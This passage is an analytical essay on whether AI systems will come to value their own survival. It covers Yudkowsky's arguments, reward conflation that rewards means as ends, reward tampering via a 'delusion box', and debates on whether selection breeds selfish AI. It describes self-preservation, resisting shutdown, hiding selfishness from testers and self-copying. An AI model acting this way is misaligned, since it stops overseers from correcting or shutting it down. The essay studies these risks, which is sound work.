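In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI controls a city's traffic and needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory to predict congestion. Someone who hates the AI removes one gigabyte. The AI has a reason to object because worse predictions mean more congestion, but it has no reason to take the removal personally. The AI may learn to distinguish its own workings from the outside world, much as it distinguishes memory from disk space, without caring about its workings for their own sake.

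Yudkowsky attributes the human tendency to take attacks personally to evolution. Natural selection acted mainly on individual organisms, so it built goals around an "I" that each person takes to mean themselves. He concludes that selection added an observer-centred goal system to human minds, one that gives the agent itself a special place among the things it values, so an AI without such a system isn't suppressing anything.

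Yudkowsky argues that a goal system need not value itself just because it refers to itself. If self-reference were enough, human goals would value only the goal system, but people value the whole person, which is the unit that reproduces. Nor does he think the self becomes a final goal by being useful, since his computer is useful to him without being a final goal. Even pain seems unnecessary to him. An AI that breaks a toe while crossing a room can reason that more stress on the fracture would keep it from crossing other rooms, so it should walk carefully and get the toe repaired.

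Yudkowsky gives good reasons to think that a mind can lack self-concern, but some ways of building a mind may still produce self-concern, such as training on text that self-concerned humans wrote.

### Why a derived rule can beat an instinct

Yudkowsky uses retaliation as a test case. Hitting back can deter further punches, and humans do it by instinct. The instinct evolved long before abstract reasoning, which is also slow in humans. Neurons fire about 200 times a second, so the brain has to prepare quick responses in advance. A computer processor runs billions of steps a second, so it can repeat a short chain of reasoning whenever it needs the conclusion.

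He estimated that an AI with a retaliation instinct would react between 0.01% and 1% faster than one that derived the response each time, because most of the computation goes into the movement itself. But the instinct would sometimes make it hit back when this harmed its other goals. For example, people who saw a machine punch a human might demand its destruction. An AI deciding whether to give itself the instinct would judge the change by its present goals, and by those goals a tiny gain in speed would not make up for worse decisions.

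The same comparison applies to self-protection. Take 1,000 occasions on which an agent could protect itself. On 980 of them, protection serves its task. On the other 20 it costs the task one unit, perhaps because a better successor is ready to take over. An agent with a derived rule makes the 20 exceptions. An agent with a hard-wired rule protects itself every time and loses 20 units. If hard-wiring saves d units of deliberation per occasion, its net benefit is

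1,000d − 20

so it pays only if d is greater than 0.02.

By Yudkowsky's estimate, that saving looks hard to reach. If a protective act uses one unit of resources, reducing that by 1% saves 0.01 units, half of the 0.02 units that hard-wiring the instinct must save to break even. With a 0.01% reduction, the act would have to use 200 units for the instinct to break even.

The threshold of 0.02 assumes that the deliberating agent never makes a mistake. A real agent may overlook some exceptions or fail to protect itself when it should. In the table, the agent loses one unit for each such mistake.

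| Agent | Exceptions it recognises | Needless lapses | Saving per occasion that justifies hard-wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberates perfectly | 20 of 20 | 0 | More than 0.020 |
| Deliberates fairly well | 15 of 20 | 5 | More than 0.010 |
| Deliberates poorly | 10 of 20 | 10 | Any saving |
| Deliberates perfectly, and one exception costs 1,000 units | 20 of 20 | 0 | More than 1.019 |

The agent in the third row gains nothing by thinking, so an instinct suits it. Many animals are probably in that position. The system in the fourth row is usually right to protect itself, but on one occasion in 1,000 it has a serious fault that its operators need to correct, and that occasion outweighs all the others.

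### Shortcuts that stop short of a final goal

A limited agent can deliberate less without valuing its survival for its own sake. Suppose full deliberation uses 0.05 units on each of 1,000 occasions, or 50 units in total. Hard-wiring survival as a goal loses only 20 units, so it does better than deliberating every time. But the agent could also protect itself by habit and run a quick check for signs that an occasion is unusual. If the checks use 0.002 units each and catch 15 of the 20 exceptions, the agent uses 2 units on checks and 0.75 on deliberating about the 15 cases, and loses 5 on the exceptions it misses. The total is 7.75 units, well below either alternative.

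An agent drops a habit once it deliberates and sees that the habit doesn't serve the task. But it judges its options by its final goals, so an agent with a large w still resists a better successor after considering the matter fully. Saving deliberation can therefore justify a habit of self-protection, but it is a weak reason for making survival a final goal.

A better reason for hard-wiring is that inflexibility can influence other people. Yudkowsky observes that people prefer allies who stay loyal even when loyalty doesn't benefit them, so a tendency to ignore circumstances can benefit the person who has it. Similarly, vandals might leave an agent alone if they knew that it always defended itself. If this saved the task more than 20 units, hard-wiring would be worthwhile even if deliberation used no resources. But operators would have good reason not to deploy a system that they knew would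 resist every shutdown.

### Accepting a loss of performance

Some of Yudkowsky's opponents expected selfish AIs to be more efficient, for instance because they would compete in markets. He disagreed, but advised builders who were certain that selfish AIs would be more efficient to "take the performance hit" and build an unselfish one. Human selfishness has limits because people have many other instincts, and becoming a threat to one's group was often a disadvantage even for our ancestors. The proposals for selfish AIs he had heard left out these limits and made the AI's own value its only final goal, which he wrote would make it selfish like a bacterium.

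He also thought that wrongly making AIs unselfish would be easier to reverse than wrongly making them selfish. An unselfish AI could help to make AIs selfish if it turned out that they ought to be, whereas a selfish AI would have a reason to prevent the opposite change.

How strongly this advice applies depends on how much damage the system could do. Suppose a selfish goal improves performance by 5%, and a disaster would destroy 1,000 times the value of the task. The improvement is worth having only if the selfish goal raises the probability of disaster by less than 1 in 20,000. For a character in a video game, which can't do much harm, the same calculation might favour selfishness. The comparison with a bacterium also applies only to a system with no other final goal, not to one with a small w alongside its task.

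### How a means can harden into an end

A builder who follows this advice may still end up with a selfish system, because training rather than a programmer determines what modern systems pursue. Yudkowsky conceded in 2001 that malfunctions that make an AI value part of itself may be more common than those that make it value an arbitrary object, but he saw no reason why the self-valuing kind should be more likely to last.

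Arbital's article on instrumental convergence makes a larger concession, that some ways of developing AI might produce a separate drive for something that is useful only as a means. Its example is human curiosity. Humans want to learn things for their own sake, whereas a perfect planner would gather information only when it was worth the effort. The article attributes this to a long period in which our ancestors could not yet plan ahead and learned by reinforcement, which strengthens whatever has worked, whether or not the animal understands why.

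Developers also train AI systems by reinforcement, using a numerical reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how a means can get into that reward. They distinguish the reward r of a state, which reflects what people want for its own sake, from its value V, which reflects the further reward they can expect to follow. A key has no reward in itself but a high value if it opens the right door. A training signal r̂ conflates the two if, apart from differences of scale, it has the form

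r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

with β greater than zero.

In the main example, an agent moves among three states. It earns nothing in the common state, where it has to spend most of its time. From there it can move to an intermediate state, where it loses 1 per step, and then to the goal, which earns a large reward and returns it to the common state. Suppose the goal earns 100 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A full round then takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

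Suppose the training signal gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1, because the goal usually comes next. A full round then earns 105, or 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The agent that scores best in training therefore never reaches the goal, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the agent can reach it only rarely.

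Such a signal can easily arise when a system learns the reward from people's choices. For example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream because she wants to be healthy. An assistant that takes this choice as evidence of what she enjoys will cook more vegetables, when it should look for a healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps by considering where each one leads, a common learning method recovers V instead of r, even with unlimited data. Developers use related methods to train language models on human preferences.

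Researchers had already seen something similar in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must use a ladder to get to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Professionals ask such patients to resist their compulsions for a minute at first, then for longer. If the AI earned reward for each short success, and cured patients stopped coming, it would earn the most reward by never curing anyone. It would seem to be protecting its job, even though keeping the job was not part of its reward.

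Self-preservation has the features that make this mistake harmful. It is usually worth little in itself, it leads to things people want, and an agent can keep doing it indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues apply their result to survival in a different way. If people want a system to shut down, a conflated signal will also reward the steps towards shutdown, and the system may stay on so that it can keep taking them.

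Their proof covers only the three-state example, although they expect the problem to arise more widely. They also mention a partial remedy from 1999, when Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to reward progress without changing which policy is best. This method rewards the agent for moving closer to the goal and penalizes it for moving away, so the agent gets no extra reward for standing on a ladder.

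### Whether trained systems show it

Evidence from language models is limited. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in grid worlds where it had to collect a key to open a door on the way to its goal, which it did reliably. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless but still influenced the agent's behaviour. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the agent was following an association from its training data, which is closer to imitation than to learning from its own experience to treat a means as an end.

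*Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, gave agents a goal in their instructions and then had them pursue an instrumental goal. In one setting, the longer they pursued it, the further their later stated goals departed from the original one. Their stated goals generally matched their behavior. This resembles a means displacing an end, but it happened within a single long session, without any training, and a new session would start again from the original instructions.

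In *AI Goals Forecast*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) describes a small neural network that learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers moved it, the network went past the cheese to the corner. Kokotajlo suggests that training might give more advanced systems drives for knowledge or resources in a similar way, because these help in many training tasks. He also gives the main counterargument, that the developers' intended goal would earn high reward in training too, so there is no obvious reason for training to produce a different one.

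Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated the chance that such substitutes would feature prominently in the goals of a hypothetical AI able to do the work of human research engineers. Their estimates were 50%, 80% and 50%. These cover every kind of substitute goal, from resources to the score counter in a video game, so the chance for survival in particular must be lower.

These findings weaken Yudkowsky's argument more as a prediction than as advice. A trained system can keep pursuing a means that is no longer useful, even when a derived rule would serve the task better. But none of the findings involves survival. A system could come to value survival for its own sake in this way only if staying in operation had affected its reward in training, or if it generalised from something similar.

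### Three ways to build a selfish agent

A system that acquired a selfish goal might not keep it in its original form. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised this problem in a 2011 essay, *Where do selfish values come from?*, which describes three possible designs.

- An agent can value its own perceptions, such as the pleasure or reward it receives.
- It can value a particular individual in the world, with a detailed description of that individual written into its goal from the start.
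- It can begin by caring about everyone and, with each new observation, stop caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

Dai's example of the first design is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

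The first and third designs have a problem when the agent expects to be copied, because its preferences change after the copying. Suppose one of the two copies will have to choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Beforehand, an egoist of the first kind can expect to become either copy with equal probability, so it values the selfish choice at 0.5 and the generous choice at 1, and hopes that the copy will be generous. After the copying, the copy that chooses gets 1 unit from the selfish option and nothing from the generous one, so it chooses selfishly. An agent of the third kind makes the same switch, because it cares about both copies only until they observe different things.

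The agent can foresee this, so it has a reason to change its own values before anyone copies it. Dai says these designs are not reflectively consistent, meaning the agent would not approve of its own way of deciding. The essay's original example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, being the kind of agent that pays is worth $4,950 on average. An egoist of the first or third kind will still refuse to pay after seeing tails.

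The second design avoids this inconsistency because the agent's goal doesn't change with what it sees. Someone in the discussion of the essay pointed out that an agent can care about one particular individual without contradiction. Selfishness is therefore not inherently unstable, although the result may look strange. If the description in the goal fits both copies, each copy counts the other's pleasure as its own and picks the 2 units. If it fits only the original, the new copy will sacrifice itself for the original, and few people would call that selfish.

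An AI of the third kind could solve its problem by turning its current values into a fixed description, which would keep it as selfish as it was at that moment. Dai observes that a human might instead decide that letting observations narrow their concern was a mistake, and go back to the values they started with. Someone who went all the way back would no longer be selfish.

Counterfactual mugging is far-fetched, but companies copy software all the time. Training that gives a system a selfish goal may not determine which copies the system counts as itself. Once the system was copied, developers could not be sure what it would protect, though they could be fairly sure that it would not simply become unselfish.

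### Agents that control their own reward

An agent of Dai's first kind can also raise its score by changing what it perceives. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines this possibility by giving a modified version of AIXI a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its observations before they arrive. An agent that maximises reward can then set its reward to the maximum of 1 at every step, whatever happens outside.

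It does so once it is confident enough that the box exists. If that probability is P, using the box is worth at least P. If the agent could expect an average reward of r̄ without using the box, and even if it could earn the full reward of 1 in a world that has no box, leaving the box alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better at the latest when

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

This is about 67% for an agent that expects to average 0.5 honestly. It rises to about 91% for one that expects to average 0.9, because a more successful agent has less to gain by cheating.

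The only remaining threat to this agent is that something in the environment might alter its program. Ring and Orseau compare it with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 as long as its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In their model, the reward-maximiser can get full reward if and only if its code is intact. The two agents therefore have the same utility at every step, so their best strategies are identical and don't depend on the assigned task.

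This argument covers a special case in which the agent knows its environment, the only possible change to its code is replacement by a simpleton that always gets zero reward, and the agent can falsify its reward while still seeing the rest of the world accurately. Ring and Orseau expect the conclusion to hold more generally. A reply, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), notes that their arguments about the delusion box are not complete proofs.

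The agent protects its code to get reward, so its self-interest is instrumental in the strict sense. In a replacement test, though, it would act as if w were very large, because a successor cannot collect reward for it.

The survival agent may not even be good at surviving. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that might delete the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent assigns this a high enough probability, it never takes that action again, even if the danger has passed. Because it no longer explores, it may miss information that would have helped it survive.

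In the same study, an agent that seeks to predict its observations also uses the box, because it can feed itself a predictable sequence. An agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, since it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. It still protects its code, because it needs intelligence to learn, but survival alone doesn't satisfy its goal. A reward-maximiser becomes a pure survivor because of what its goal refers to, and high capability alone is not enough to produce this result.

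Yudkowsky had considered a similar problem ten years earlier. He argued that an AI whose goals concern the outside world would judge a future to be a failure if its measure of success rose sharply but its goals went unmet. *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes a design along these lines. The agent infers a model of its environment and then calculates utility from that model, so it gains nothing by falsifying its observations.

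Present-day AI systems learn from reward, so it is important to know whether they also pursue it as a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent committed to maximising its reward would tamper with that reward if it could. It compares the agent to a bear that performs tricks for fish and then finds out where the fish come from. The agent would also have to stop people from ending the tampering, so even the prospect of tampering later would give it a strong reason to preserve itself now.

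That argument applies only to a system whose goal is reward, and training on reward doesn't necessarily produce such a system. Kokotajlo points out that reinforcement shapes human behaviour too, but most people don't organise their lives around it, with the possible exception of drug addicts. He gave a 50% chance that reinforcement would feature prominently among the hypothetical system's goals, while his two colleagues gave 5% and 20%.

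### How the reward scale can reverse the drive

Even a pure reward-maximiser's drive to survive depends on how its designers set the reward scale. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) start from the fact that the probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, after which it observes nothing and does nothing. They prove that the agent behaves as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of zero.

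The reward for death is zero. If all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, nothing is worse than death, and an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that would certainly kill it. If all other rewards are negative, death is the best outcome, and the agent takes the first opportunity to die. Adding the same number to every reward normally does not change what such an agent does, but here it reverses the agent's attitude to survival because the reward for death stays at zero while the others change.

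*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which the reversal is easy to calculate. At each step, the agent can take a safe action that earns 1, or a risky one that earns 2 but has a 50% chance of killing it before it collects. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking the safe action is therefore worth 1, while always taking the risky one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …), or about 0.67. The table shows what happens if the designers subtract 3 from both rewards.

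| Reward for safe and risky action | Reward for being dead | Value of playing safe | Value of taking the risk | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Safe |
| −2 and −1 | 0 | −2.00 | −0.33 | Risky |
| −2 and −1 | −3 | −2.00 | −2.33 | Safe |

In the third row the designers have also subtracted 3 from the reward for death, and the agent's original preference returns.

The effect also occurs outside AIXI. Designers often give a robot a small penalty for each step so that it will hurry, and a run that ends early incurs no further penalties. Suppose the goal is 15 steps away and earns 10 points, and each step loses 1 point. Reaching the goal scores −5, while ending the run by falling into a pit two steps away scores −2. A robot that maximises its score will choose the pit. By adding the step penalty, the designers have unintentionally determined how much the robot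 values staying in operation.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety device. A system that prefers death would destroy itself once it was capable enough to do so, instead of improving itself further, and nobody would need to specify in advance what counts as too capable. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that a safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design. The agents they study are impossible to compute, so real systems may behave differently.

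Reading the missing probability as the chance of death is also open to dispute. Hutter, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, and Wyeth argue in the later one that it is equally natural to read it as ignorance about what comes next. They know of no strong arguments that it tends to match the chance of death. On their reading, the agent's attitude to survival depends on how its designer decides it should treat what it can't predict.

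An agent that avoids death may also misjudge how likely it is to die. It never observes its own death, so every dangerous step it survives makes the world look safer. Suppose AIXI starts out considering two otherwise identical worlds equally likely, one safe and one that kills it with a probability of 10% at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it is 89% confident that it lives in the safe one. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the danger on the path it takes falls towards zero, even if the true danger remains. This false confidence comes only from risks it has taken and survived, so an agent that has always stayed away from a cliff learns nothing about the fall and continues to avoid it.

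## Whether selection will breed selfish systems: the evolutionary argument

Selfish goals could also spread without anyone designing them. If many AI systems compete and some are slightly more selfish than others, the more selfish ones might end up with more copies. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between armed forces will have this effect.

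### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions that are together sufficient for natural selection:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Retention: later individuals tend to resemble the earlier ones they come from.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

The conditions don't involve genes, so they can also apply to products. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Developers added features such as tabs and video, users moved to the browsers that had them, and Internet Explorer fell out of use. Its successor, Microsoft Edge, uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

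AI systems seem to meet all three conditions. Companies adapt models to different tasks, which produces variation. Developers who train a new model from scratch still reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before, so the new model resembles older ones. Customers also adopt some models more than others.

The Price equation describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

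Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies a system leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The other term accounts for differences in the trait between a system and its copies. Let z be 1 for a selfish system and 0 for any other, and suppose that 1% of systems are selfish and leave 5% more copies than the rest. With exact copying, the selfish systems' share rises to about 1.05% in one generation. If developers also retrain 10% of the selfish copies so that they are no longer selfish, the share falls to about 0.94%. The equation holds whatever causes the differences in w, even if an engineer deliberately chooses which systems to copy.

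Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps a system's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. This definition is much broader than final self-interest, so Hendrycks could be right about which systems will spread even if none of them valued its own survival.

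Some of Hendrycks's examples concern survival. An AI that has become part of a company's daily operations is harder to switch off than one that works separately, so hard-to-remove systems should accumulate over time. Other examples concern ethical limits. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", and will do better whenever breaking the law brings an advantage. Hendrycks expects companies under competitive pressure to loosen such rules and leave more decisions to AIs, eventually including how to build new AIs.

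### Kinship and reciprocity

Natural selection has also produced altruism. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving the colony. Biologists explain many such cases by kinship. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when

r × b > c

where c is what helping costs the helper in reproduction, b is what the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. If helping costs 1 and the recipient gains 3, helping spreads when r is above 1/3.

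Hendrycks reverses this inequality, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. People and AI systems share almost no heritable information, so r is close to zero, and even a large benefit to people wouldn't outweigh a small cost to the AI. Two exact copies of a model have an r of 1, so kinship would lead AIs to favour one another.

Reciprocity can lead unrelated individuals to cooperate, because an animal that helps another may have the favour returned or gain a reputation that leads others to help it. Hendrycks thinks this would restrain AIs only as long as people had something to offer them. He notes that humans rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens can do little for them in return. He also rejects competition between groups as a safeguard, because a group made up only of AIs would beat a mixed group once the humans in it added nothing.

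At present, however, people decide which AI systems to copy, so they can offer those systems what matters most for selection. A system that gives up something to serve its users can spread widely if they choose it. Hendrycks's argument about reciprocity therefore applies to a later stage, when AIs no longer depend on people to copy them.

### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but they deny that selfishness follows. They argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. To show that AIs undergo natural selection, he uses the minimal definition, Lewontin's conditions, which don't specify who or what does the selecting. He then predicts the results as if nobody were directing the selection.

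The evolution of dogs meets all three conditions, but many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI systems are domesticated by that standard, since developers created GPT-5 and it did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich also use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit small, undirected changes from a few parents. AI engineers make large changes on purpose and take ideas from rival companies, so lines of descent mix and selection has less opportunity to build up a trait gradually. Brooks (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, discusses the same kind of borrowing as a danger. Bacteria can acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, and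 a language model might similarly find code that helps it copy itself. Borrowing can thus speed up change while making its direction harder to predict from selection, because what a system borrows would depend on what its engineers, or the system itself, were looking for.

Boudry and Friederich emphasise that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. Armed forces could breed AIs to be lethal, just as some people have bred dogs to fight. Domestication can also leave old instincts in place. In a plain-language version of the argument, Boudry points out that after thousands of years of breeding, cattle, sheep and pigs still fight for their lives at slaughter, an instinct their ancestors acquired in the wild. AI models have no such ancestors, although text by self-interested humans might give them something similar to start from.

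Boudry and Friederich do not expect market competition alone to breed selfish AI. Aviation became safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety, regulators demanded it and accidents were expensive. But passengers hear about crashes, whereas an AI's customers may see no sign of a dangerous tendency. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is more opaque than aircraft and has a much wider range of uses, but reply that breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics. Selection can therefore be deliberate without such understanding, but it can still produce traits the breeder did not want, as in their own example of potato varieties that unexpectedly turned poisonous.

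### How much testing is enough

Whether breeders can keep selfishness out depends on how fast it spreads and how often they catch it. Suppose a selfish variant makes copies 5% faster than other systems, and testers remove a fraction d of its copies in each generation. Relative to the others, its numbers change by a factor of

1.05 × (1 − d)

per generation. The variant spreads if this is above 1, which means that d is below 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%. If d is higher, the variant dies out.

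| Selfish copies removed per generation | Growth factor | What happens to a variant that starts at 1% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.050 | Reaches half after about 94 generations |
| 3% | 1.019 | Reaches half after about 251 generations |
| 4.8% | 1.000 | Stays near 1% |
| 10% | 0.945 | Falls to 1 in 28,000 after 100 generations |
| 50% | 0.525 | Falls to 1 in 62,000 after 10 generations |

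Testers can therefore miss most selfish copies and still keep selfishness from spreading, as long as its advantage is small. If a selfish variant copies itself 5% faster than the other systems, testers must remove more than 4.8% of its copies. If it copies itself twice as fast, they must remove more than half. If testers also wrongly remove 3% of the other systems, the threshold for the 5% variant rises from 4.8% to about 7.6%.

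Testing may never eliminate selfishness if something keeps producing it. Suppose a flaw in training turns one in every 1,000 ordinary systems selfish each generation. If testing removes 10% of selfish systems each generation, their share settles at about 1.8%.

Commercial models don't reproduce quite like this. All copies of a model share the same weights, so a developer who finds a selfish tendency in one copy can retrain or withdraw them all, but a tendency that testers miss reaches every user. Generations are also long. If each took six months, a selfish variant that nobody removed would take 47 years to grow from 1% to half of the population. Hendrycks imagines AIs that modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At 100 generations an hour, the same change would take less than an hour, leaving people little time to test anything.

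### Traits that testers cannot see

A system that understands how people select AIs might hide its selfishness in order to be selected. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system would have a reason to do this, but they call the objection nearly circular. A system hides its selfishness to protect itself only if it is already selfish, so hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a Darwinian version of the objection would need many generations of systems, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against the trait at any stage.

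This is a good answer to the claim that selection creates selfishness, but selection could also preserve selfishness that arose in another way, such as from a training signal that rewarded a means as if it were an end. Suppose testers remove 10% of openly selfish copies but only 2% of selfish copies that behave well under testing. Under these tests, the open variant shrinks by 5.5% per generation relative to ordinary systems, while the hidden one grows by 2.9%.

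Hiding also doesn't require a motive. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know it is deceiving anyone. Similarly, a variant that happens to misbehave only in situations the tests leave out will survive them without understanding them or wanting to survive. In his 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce such deception. He argues that this would take many generations in which deceptive systems outcompeted honest ones, whereas AI companies retrain models they catch deceiving people.

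Whether selection breeds selfishness also depends on what the breeders reward. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that selecting for efficiency on a problem would favour a system that wants to solve the problem. Selection for results would work against an agent with a hard-wired instinct to protect itself, but only if the tests included situations in which protecting itself would hurt its performance on the task. If survival helped the task in every test, an agent that valued survival for its own sake would score as well as one that valued only the task.

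### Evolved robots and self-copying programs

Experiments with evolving robots show that selection can produce either sharing or selfishness. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated groups of foraging robots that could share food or keep it. Whether the robots evolved to share depended on how closely related they were and on the costs and benefits of sharing, as Hamilton's rule predicts. In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, Floreano and Keller (2010) report that robots with simple, randomly mutating neural networks needed only a few hundred generations to evolve cooperation and even altruism.

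*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a starker contrast. Populations of 100 simulated robots evolved for 500 generations. In ten runs, each robot worked with a clone of itself, and in ten others, with a random, unrelated partner. Robots with clones came to help each other often. Robots with unrelated partners became efficient foragers but helped very little, and the best of them helped less than they would have by chance, which means they actively avoided helping. The robots in this part of the study had no memory, so they could not have repaid a favour.

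*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* points out that evolutionary robotics models artificial selection rather than natural selection. In this respect the experiments resemble AI development. People wrote the scoring rules and controlled which robots reproduced, but some of the robots still evolved to withhold help, so control over reproduction is not enough to prevent selfish behaviour. A breeder who rewards each individual for its own results can get selfish behaviour without wanting it, and a developer who scores AI agents one at a time might make the same mistake. The resemblance is otherwise weak, because developers train language models with methods that adjust them towards a goal instead of waiting for useful random mutations. The robots were also selfish only in Hendrycks's broad sense, because a robot that keeps its food need not value its own existence.

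The program Tierra is closer to selection in the wild. The ecologist Tom Ray filled part of a computer's memory with small programs that copied themselves, made copying errors, and competed for memory and processing time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that shorter programs, which copied themselves faster, spread through the population. Parasites then appeared that could reproduce only by using other programs. Defences against parasites evolved, as did new parasites that exploited the first ones. Cooperation also evolved. Ray had not set any of these traits as a goal. Current AI models don't reproduce in this way, but Tierra shows that software can evolve to exploit other software when nobody selects against this.

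### The dispute over evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels argue that AI systems capable of full Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Tierra was an ecosystem in this sense, though it was closed off.

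They think even breeders could lose control. People have bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control. But people will breed AIs for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive them or escape. Boudry replies that chess programs have been far better than any human for some time and are no harder to control than before. In his view, a desire for dominance must come either from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

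The two sides partly address different questions, since Müller and colleagues are concerned with the ability to escape and Boudry with the motive. Chess programs show that skill doesn't bring a motive with it, but they are poor evidence about the ability to escape, because an AI agent that can operate computers has far more opportunities to do so. In the breeding calculation, greater ability lowers d even if it doesn't make selfishness more advantageous. A system that protects itself only for the sake of its task could also have a motive without any blind selection.

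They also disagree about how close current methods are to an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improves AI coding agents over many rounds, is "edging closer" to one. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests that version on programming tasks. The agents also get better at rewriting themselves. Boudry regards this as breeding, because humans chose the programming tests that determine which agents reproduce. He is right that humans set the criteria, but even a system that fits the breeder scenario could produce many generations before anyone looked closely at the results.

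Another disagreement concerns models whose weights anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues compare the result to an ecology, because users, hobbyists and attackers all select for different things. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which thousands of breeders developed crops without central direction. He thinks such varied preferences make it less likely that all AIs will become selfish. Still, some people might select for systems that evade filters or keep users talking, and whether that selection counted as blind would matter little to everyone else.

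Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs competing for many generations without human supervision could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral". They also think that superintelligent AIs might direct their own evolution, which would then no longer be blind. Their successors would depend on those AIs' goals, and so could still be selfish.

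Once AIs were feral, attempts to remove them could make matters worse. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares this to antibiotic resistance, because any imperfect control selects most strongly for the ability to escape it. Boudry accepts this but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. A commenter on his essay adds that feral dogs remain friendlier than wolves because they descend from animals that people bred. If that holds for software, how docile AIs were before they escaped would matter a good deal.

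In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note that AI systems have already copied themselves, in one study without explicit prompting and in another by exploiting weaknesses in the machines that hosted the copies. They don't attribute this copying to evolution, but it removes one obstacle to an ecosystem. They also argue that testers can examine only a complex system's behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by their outward traits. That comparison is less reassuring when one AI failure could do far more damage than a dog. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), think regulators will need measurable thresholds before they can use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems. The breeding calculation suggests measuring how much faster a variant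 spreads and how often testers catch it.

### Personas that spread through users

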